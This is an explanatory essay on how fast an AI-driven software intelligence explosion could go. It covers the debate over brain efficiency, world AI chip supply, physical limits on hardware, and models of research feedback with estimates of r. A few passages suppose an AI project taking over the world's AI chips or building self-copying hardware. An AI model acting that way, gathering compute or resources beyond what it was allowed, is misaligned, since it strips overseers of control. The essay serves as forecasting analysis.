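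Other technologies have improved by much more than AI software has so far. The reader who corrected the sum noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, while the disputed OOMs start from the level of the brain. He still considered it reasonable to raise the maximum improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 OOMs, although 16 seemed too high to him. In the model, this change raised the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year by about ten percentage points.

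### Cannell's case that the brain is close to the limit

Cannell, who has studied neuroscience and deep learning and programs graphics chips, believes that evolution left little room to improve on the brain. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain computes with about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the true factor is about ten or less for a brain of its size.

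Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Cannell argues that a working device must use far more, because its switches must be reliable and its signals must travel along wires. A strong synapse does something like a multiplication at 8-bit precision, which takes about 100,000 charged particles with analog signals. By Cannell's calculation, all the synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and the wiring needs about the same. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts.

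The case for efficient learning is less direct. People take between a tenth of a second and one second to recognize what is in a picture. Neurons are so slow that this leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred consecutive steps, so the brain can't be using many unnecessary ones. AI has also become more like the brain as it has improved. Networks trained on natural images develop early layers like those in the visual system, which suggests that engineering and evolution produced similar solutions.

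Cannell concludes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that if both the brain and the mind are efficient, there is little or no room for recursive self-improvement. On this view, human-level AI should need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence should need far more. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude above the top of Cannell's range for a human lifetime and 2.3 above the bottom. If he is right, software improvements alone would gain at most a couple of orders of magnitude, and further progress would need more chips.

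*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the physics. A central disagreement is whether erasing a bit reliably must use about 50 times the theoretical minimum energy. Cannell answered that Landauer and several later researchers had analyzed errors the same way he did.

Energy matters less to a software sprint than this debate suggests. The chips already exist, so progress depends on how much an AI learns from each operation they perform. Readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also objected that an AI could be bigger, with a "brain the size of a factory". A jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it can carry passengers. Cannell accepts that AI can far surpass people, and expects energy to become a larger part of its cost and to affect the speed of a takeoff. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* proposed that a takeoff would start with algorithms as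 capable as the brain's, whether or not the hardware was as efficient.

Cannell's evidence about learning is much thinner than the evidence about energy. It comes mainly from vision and board games, and one of the figures for games is wrong. Cannell estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. But the estimate assumes 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, and Cannell used 4 million. At 100 positions per game, the correct figure would be 4 million games. Cannell also says it is difficult to draw strong conclusions about the brain's circuits. In language, Cannell estimated that a GPT-style model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, which leaves plenty of room for AI to improve before it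 learns as efficiently as the brain. Cannell also sets aside the methods of thinking that people learn, such as those for discovering theories in physics or new AI algorithms. Those methods are still improving quickly, and an AI could improve them too.

### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper algorithm

Byrnes expects AI to reach and surpass human ability by a very different route. In 2025 he argued that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has, and that their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He expects that once someone finds this core, human-level AI will run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card and need no more than that for training.

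Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he describes as a nearly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The small genome that specifies it has changed little in the few million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savanna. No theory explains how the cortex learns. If one did, Byrnes argues, programmers could use it to build an AI that learned any job as people do, without special training data for each.

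In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very cautious upper limit on the compute AGI would need, because programmers would have to reproduce only what the neurons compute. Simulating the neurons themselves would be inefficient, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. Byrnes guesses that avoiding this could reduce the requirement by a factor of 100, to 10¹² FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with this card would be enough for an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

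Byrnes expected training the new kind of AI to take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2.5 × 10²¹. This is 4.6 OOMs below a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 6.6 below one of 10²⁸. Almost all of this headroom would come from matching the brain. Byrnes thought a better design than the brain's might only cut the compute by about half, for example by leaving out the sense of smell. An AI could still become far more capable than people by using a larger network, running faster, or combining what many copies had learned, but a larger network would need more compute.

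One objection is that a graphics card can't use its full speed on brain-like computation. A reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP per second only when it multiplies dense matrices, in which most of the numbers are nonzero. The brain's activity is sparse, with few connections in use at any moment.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Storing 100 trillion weights at 8 bits each takes 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the memory of an RTX 4090. Cannell estimated that running a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 graphics cards, which could run 1,000 copies at once. In reply to this kind of argument, Byrnes wrote that most synapses don't hold separate pieces of knowledge. He estimated that everything a brain has learned takes up at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on one card. The two estimates of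 the brain's contents, 10¹⁵ bits and 10¹¹ bits, are 4 OOMs apart, and no experiment has settled which is closer to the truth.

Others doubt that a much better algorithm exists. Several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well, which could mean that the learning method no longer matters much and only scale does. It could also mean that all these designs share a weakness that the brain doesn't have. One estimate in 2025 put the cost of as much compute as a human lifetime of learning at about $200,000, so researchers can now afford to search more widely. But they have already trained many models with more compute than that, and none has learned as efficiently as a person.

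Byrnes replied that a simple idea can take a long time to find even when the rewards are large. His examples include wheels on suitcases and a simple framework for reasoning about cause and effect that took researchers decades to find. He also predicted that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines. That prediction looks doubtful now that a Claude model has found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Such systems might also discover the better learning algorithm that Byrnes has in mind.

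That possibility matters because Byrnes doubts that a long series of small improvements can take software very far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a long-running disagreement in machine learning about whether researchers using a given method soon get close to the best it can do on their hardware and data, or whether thousands of person-years of further discoveries would together make it many times more efficient. Byrnes takes the first view and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it. If he is right, a sprint that only refined existing methods would stall early, while one that found the brain's method could gain several orders of magnitude in efficiency from a single discovery.

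## How much compute there is and how soon more could be built

Better software multiplies whatever compute an AI project has, so the size of a takeoff also depends on how many chips the project can use. The project would start with the chips it already controls. It might then gain access to the world's other AI chips, and eventually to chips built after the takeoff began.

### The world's AI chips

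AI chips differ greatly in speed, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Chips take weeks or months to install, so fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

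The stock has grown quickly since then. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew sixfold. If the recent rate holds through 2026, cumulative sales will pass 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year, with about 40 million running. These totals could easily be off by a factor of 1.5.

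The number of operations a chip can perform is a poor guide to how well it runs agents. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and chips that share a model have to exchange results. Faster memory and connections therefore help even if the chip does no more arithmetic. Jason Li of Epoch AI reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each rated operation became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. The AIs doing research in a takeoff would be agents, so the stock of chips could support more of them than its rated speed suggests.

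Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

The chips are also spread over many sites. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center. It estimates that a former largest site, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or about 2% of the chips running worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that together hold only 44% of the world's AI compute. A training run that used every AI chip would have to keep sending updates between distant sites, which would slow it down. But copies of an AI working on separate research problems could run at any site.

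Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips. If Steven Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could run on one gaming graphics card, the world's gaming computers would also add to the available compute.

### What one developer controls

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table compares these central estimates with a world total of 16 million running chips.

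| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

If OpenAI had taken over every AI chip running at that time, its compute would have grown about ninefold, or just under one order of magnitude (OOM). SpaceXAI's would have grown 26-fold, or 1.4 OOMs.

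These possible gains are shrinking because the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's total. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again during the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100 equivalents, and the world total would be only about six times as large. Epoch AI also worked through a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%, leaving few other chips for a takeoff that began then to use.

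The fastest way for a developer to get more chips is to rent them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal required no new construction, but xAI had to give up the compute that Anthropic gained. A project that tried to rent a large part of the world's chips would have to outbid their current users.

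Developers use only part of their compute to create better AI. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to serve users. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

OpenAI could therefore have doubled its research compute, a gain of 0.3 OOMs, by shutting down its products. But it would have lost most of its revenue, so it could hardly have kept paying rent on the chips for long.

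OpenAI could also have trained models faster by pausing experiments. Half of its compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilization, these could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three days. The largest run with a published estimate, GPT-6 Astra's, would have taken about a month on the same hardware, based on Our World in Data's estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

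### A human lifetime of learning in 17 minutes

By one estimate, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly as many as one H100. At that rate, thirty years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A million H100s do 10²¹ operations per second at full use, so they could perform that many in about 17 minutes, or about 42 minutes at 40% utilization.

The calculation suggests that a shortage of arithmetic would not prevent a very large takeoff. A million chips at full use for three months could perform as many operations as about 7,800 human lifetimes of learning. If AI software learned as efficiently as the brain, a developer could train a successor on those chips in less than an hour and would spend most of its time on other work, such as deciding what to teach it. If the software also ran as efficiently as the brain, the chips running at the end of 2026 could support about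 40 million human-level minds working at human speed, one for every 200 people.

No existing software learns that efficiently. GPT-6 Astra's training took about as many operations as 940 lifetimes of learning. The calculation describes what the hardware could do once software had closed this gap, and closing it would be one of the main achievements of a software sprint.

It also assumes that learning can be divided among the chips. A person learns one moment at a time. If a lifetime contains 10 billion moments, as Jacob Cannell estimates, a machine that went through them one by one in 1,000 seconds would spend a ten-millionth of a second on each. Light travels only 30 meters in that time, so chips at opposite ends of a large data center could not exchange a signal. The machine would have to learn from many moments at once and combine the results, as in training today. That works badly when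 one lesson depends on another, as calculus depends on algebra.

Memory is also a limit. At one byte per synapse, one brain would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The million chips could do the arithmetic of a million brains but store only 800 different ones, and many minds would therefore have to share weights. On Byrnes's much lower estimate, one chip could hold several minds. Training takes more memory than this on either estimate, because the program has to store extra numbers for each weight.

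### Why new chips arrive slowly

At the growth rate of 2026, chips sold in the first three months of 2027 would add about 25% to the total stock, or 0.1 OOMs. A full year of sales would add about 0.4 OOMs. A sprint lasting only months would therefore get little from new chips unless the AI found a way to produce them much faster.

The time needed depends on how much of the supply chain has to change.

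| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Installing finished chips in a data center | Weeks to three months |
| Putting new chip technology into existing factories and making a stock of chips | Many months |
| Building a large data center and connecting its power | Up to two years |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |

Redesigning a chip can be the quickest way to improve hardware because, as Forethought points out, factories can often start printing a new design without delay. But some improvements need new manufacturing equipment, which other companies have to build and install before production begins.

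AI chip production depends on very few suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Three other companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and in late 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production. Doubling one supplier's output would not double the supply of chips if the others' output stayed the same.

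Output can still jump when suppliers have prepared for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful. An AI project with enough money might also persuade TSMC and the memory makers to switch production from smartphones and other products to AI.

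Money and electricity would limit how much more compute could be built. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending ten times as much would take nearly a tenth of that output. New chips also need power, and data centers have become unpopular. A Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area.

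AI could shorten some of these delays by planning construction, designing better factories and running robots. But hardware research is harder to automate than software research because its experiments are physical. Forethought also notes that specialists pass much of the necessary knowledge to one another without writing it down in a form that an AI company could use for training.

### Physical limits on hardware

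Over a longer period, chips could come to perform many more operations per joule of energy. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that current kinds of chips could become about 200 times as efficient, a gain of roughly 2 OOMs. The energy efficiency of leading chips has been improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

Chips that work differently from today's could be more energy-efficient still, up to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

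An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result takes in 16 bits and keeps 8, so it erases 8. Davidson and colleagues allowed for a few more erasures and rounded the total to 10. A chip at Landauer's limit could then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's best figure is about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs.

This maximum could be too high or too low. If Cannell is right that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times the theoretical minimum energy, the possible gain falls to a factor of about 60,000, or 4.8 OOMs. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in principle exceed this maximum.

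Companies could also build many more chips, and Davidson and colleagues treated energy as the limit on how many. They estimated in early 2025 that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. A hundredfold increase would raise that share to 10% to 30%. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world economy uses now. Multiplying the hundredfold and 3,000-fold increases gives 300,000 times as much energy for AI, a gain of about 5 OOMs.

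AI has already used some of this room for growth. By late 2025, its data centers could draw tens of gigawatts. If the total was 30 gigawatts, running them at full power would take almost 1% of the world's electricity, so AI's share could grow by a factor closer to 10 to 30 than to 100.

The solar figure is also more of a theoretical ceiling than a plan. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Capturing a tenth of it would still allow a gain of about 4 OOMs.

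The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so collecting all of it in space would add another 9 OOMs to chip production. Including 6 OOMs from more efficient chips, hardware could provide about 11 OOMs using energy collected on Earth and 20 using the Sun's whole output. Davidson and Houlden estimated the software headroom at 6 to 16 OOMs.

### Moving from software to hardware without a pause

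If software gains run out before large quantities of new hardware arrive, the takeoff slows until the hardware is available. Forethought describes one scenario in which a rapid takeoff stalls after software improves by about 3 orders of magnitude, and further progress depends on slower improvements in chips and factories. In another, software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI greatly reduces the time needed to design and build chips. Hardware growth then becomes the main source of progress before software progress visibly slows.

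The stock of chips would also have to grow fast enough to replace the lost software gains. If software efficiency was doubling every month just before it reached its limit, the stock of chips would then have to double every month to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. In 2026 the stock took about nine months to double, so sustaining that growth would require a much faster way of making chips.

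One answer to the LessWrong question suggested that the AI could use nanotechnology to build hardware from extremely small parts, possibly molecule by molecule. If the machines could copy themselves, they could increase production without more conventional factories. Suppose the first machine had the computing power of one H100 and the total doubled every two days. After about 51 days, the machines would match the 50 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026, provided they had enough energy and materials.

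A population of fruit flies can double in days, and every new fly has a brain, so some kinds of computing hardware can multiply that quickly. Forethought argues that machines designed only to multiply might be even faster, because evolution probably did not find the fastest possible design. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Computers that can may take longer to build, and nobody has made a machine that copies itself and produces them.

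The AI would have to invent the first such machine in ordinary laboratories. It could do much of the design work in simulation, but it would still have to make real parts, find out why they failed and try again. If that took a year and the software gains ran out after three months, the takeoff would depend on conventional chip production for the nine months in between.

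## Whether each gain speeds up the next

How long a software sprint takes depends on two opposing effects. Each software improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, each gain speeds up the next.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to illustrate how each gain in software efficiency may or may not speed up the next. In the model, one AI writes one research paper a month on fixed hardware. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling requires six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that requires 18, four copies need four and a half months. Efficiency keeps rising in this case, but each doubling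 takes 50% longer than the last.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it. Even infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total, so in the toy model efficiency becomes infinite by then.

Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. The returns to software research, r, equal 1 when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. In the slowing example r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7.

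### From Jones's equation to a rule for doubling times

The toy model leaves out duplicated work and the compute needed for experiments. To include them, most formal models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to software, it is

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β).

Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and a is a constant. The power λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so that twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The power β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

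If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as software improves, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. Jones suggested that technology had allowed their number to grow by supporting a larger population.

AI researchers could multiply much faster than people. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers that can run (R) rises in proportion to software efficiency (S). In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) substitutes this into Jones's equation and finds that the rate of improvement becomes proportional to S^(1+λ−β). The percentage growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

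*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds experiments to research effort, which becomes L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labor, C is the compute available for experiments, and α is the importance of labor relative to compute. L grows with the software level S, while C stays fixed. Dividing Jones's equation by S then gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Each time software doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λα−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last.

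Davidson and Houlden rewrite this using two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is p = λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labor suddenly doubles. The other is r = λα/β. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Their middle estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p determines how sharply. If p is 1, as in the toy model, an r of 0.6 makes each doubling 59% longer than the last. If p is 0.3, the same r makes each doubling only 15% longer. For a given r, a lower p also means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

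When r is above 1 and never changes, software becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, because the model would stop matching reality first. Even in theory, acceleration doesn't always lead to such a date. If the rate of improvement were proportional to S log S, for example, software would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date.

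### How much faster research would go at the start

A forecast also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher at an AI company, and that each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labor by 900, but they estimate that software progress would become only 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

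The evidence includes a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates of the total effect imply software progress about 10 times as fast, while their estimates for separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, imply 28 times.

The growth model gives a 15-fold increase in pace. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

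They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, much faster than the usual estimate for training efficiency of eight or nine months. They shorten the usual estimate to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then halve it to three months because they measure software by how much research labor it can supply. More efficient training produces more capable AI, and they estimate that the extra capability is worth twice as many doublings as running more copies.

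With an eightfold initial speed-up, the first doubling takes three eighths of a month, or about 11 days.

### Ten doublings and twenty

At r = 0.6, each doubling of software takes 15% longer than the last. The tenth takes about 1.3 months, and the first ten take a total of 7.6 months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and the first ten take 3.2 months. Even with the slowdown at r = 0.6, software improves about a thousandfold in less than eight months.

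The full model also has a ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress away. They lower r by the same amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Software supplies half of recent progress and doubles four times a year, so a year of total progress counts as eight doublings. In the middle case, the ceiling is 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings, away. The table shows how long the sprint takes with and without this decline in r.

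| Doublings of software | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, with r constant | 7.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10, with r falling | 8.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 20, with r constant | 38 months | 5.5 months |
| 20, with r falling | 60 months | 6.1 months |

The difference between the two values of r is modest over ten doublings but very large over twenty. A takeoff with r below 1 could therefore make a lot of progress before slowing down, but it would make less than an accelerating one in a similar time.

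These are doublings in labor terms. Ten of them correspond to about five doublings of training efficiency, which is a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). A gain of 3 OOMs in training efficiency takes about twenty labor doublings. With r falling from 0.6, the sprint would gain 1.5 OOMs in about eight months but would need five years to gain 3. (The conversions are rounded and don't match perfectly. Eight labor doublings multiply training efficiency by 16, although Davidson and Houlden also treat a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute.)

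Forethought gives another example of how far a slowing process can go. It assumes that r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, and it ignores duplicated work. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

In the middle case, acceleration stops after about 15 doublings, a sixth of the way to the ceiling, when r has fallen from 1.2 to below 1. By then a doubling takes between eight and nine days instead of 11, and after that the doublings get longer again. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, compared with 32 if every doubling had taken 11 days.

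Nearly all the speed in this case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump. Feedback mainly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would otherwise slow progress. If the initial speed-up were 2 instead of 8, every duration in the table would be four times as long, and ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take more than a year.

The times in the table also depend on the three-month doubling time. In Forethought's earlier comparison, training efficiency doubled about half as often for developers whose compute stayed fixed. Davidson and Houlden reduce r to allow for fixed hardware but do not lengthen the three-month doubling time. If a sprint started from the slower rate, all the times would nearly double.

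### How r falls from 1.4 to 1.2

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by looking at what people have achieved. They usually have to measure research effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in researchers' skill.

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, which they consider the best data available. In this field, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They then make five adjustments.

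| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits when the sprint begins | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r. This factor of two combines estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The second adjustment multiplies r by 1.45 to allow for methods such as fine-tuning and better prompts.

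The reduction in r from 3 to 1.7 accounts for methods that researchers could discover only because they had larger computers. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency of image recognition doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it measured progress at a fixed level of ability. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. The last reduction assumes that software will be about 3 orders of magnitude closer to its limits by 2030.

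The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so a modest change to any of them could move r to the other side of 1. For example, without the adjustment for more capable AI, r would be about 0.6, as in the slowing sprint.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for running efficiency alone, which avoids deciding how many copies a more capable AI is worth. They get 1 to 2 but leave out the reductions for fixed hardware and for improvements becoming harder to find. With those reductions, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends largely on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

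The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden assume a log-uniform distribution over that range, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

### Estimates from other fields

Estimates from other kinds of software, which Forethought and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, report, vary widely.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
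|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition, Epoch AI's first estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition, a later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but researchers made this progress while computers kept getting faster. Forethought first estimated r at 1 to 4 after allowing for better capabilities and improvements made after training, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. The upper end applies if better prompts and similar methods can keep producing large gains, and the lower end if progress needs large experiments.

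Tadepalli also questions whether a single measure of software can describe research. In the standard model, enough less able researchers can always replace a better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Efficiency determines how much work AI does with a given amount of compute, while capability determines how many tasks it can do. An AI that becomes more efficient without learning new tasks eventually has to wait for people to finish theirs. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, it has to spread the same amount of labor over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both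 improve quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency, the counterpart of r, by dividing efficiency's growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The returns for capability are higher, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. They come from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before.

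Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of a takeoff, because the simulations draw on noisy data about past progress. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations, so it is more likely to hold back a takeoff.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. Among the fifth of simulations where it improves fastest, progress keeps accelerating in 85%, compared with none in the slowest fifth. Steven Byrnes estimates that core learning methods improve by about 30% a year, which would put the returns at only 0.3, although his figure excludes better data and several other sources of progress.

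### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. The table shows how often the model compressed a given amount of recent AI progress into a shorter period.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

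Three years of progress corresponds to 24 doublings in labor terms, which take about seven months under the middle estimates. Ten years corresponds to 80 doublings, which would use up nearly all of the room below the middle estimate of the ceiling. A sprint that large generally requires a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software gets close to it.

Only software improves in the simulation, but its progress is measured against recent progress from both better software and more compute. Software is counted as half of that recent progress, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of recent software progress. Davidson and Houlden concluded that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year and might exceed ten times. They did not expect it to reach thirty times without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

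These simulations begin with AI that can already do all the research. In reality, weaker systems would speed up research before then and find many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden therefore tested a version in which AI at first speeds up software progress by 10%, then builds up to its full effect over five years.

This version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so it raises the median r to 1.7 and places the ceiling 3 orders of magnitude further away. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one stays close to 60%, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rises to 32%, probably because of these changes. The extra progress starts from a less advanced AI, so it would not necessarily take the AI further beyond human ability.

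For its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied less on estimates of r. It instead estimated how long people would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, then how much AI would speed them up. It expected AI progress to become 5 times as fast with an AI that matches the best human programmers, and 417 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher.

Davidson and Houlden start with an AI closer to the programmer than to the researcher, so much of the difference between 8 and 417 comes from the AI's assumed starting ability. Their model gives a roughly 20% chance that the takeoff is faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

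### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Partial automation already produces some feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or compute. The paper measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They estimated that training efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. At that ratio, research inputs have to double for efficiency to double again. They also found that models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher on the index, and assumed that doubling training efficiency would have the same effect.

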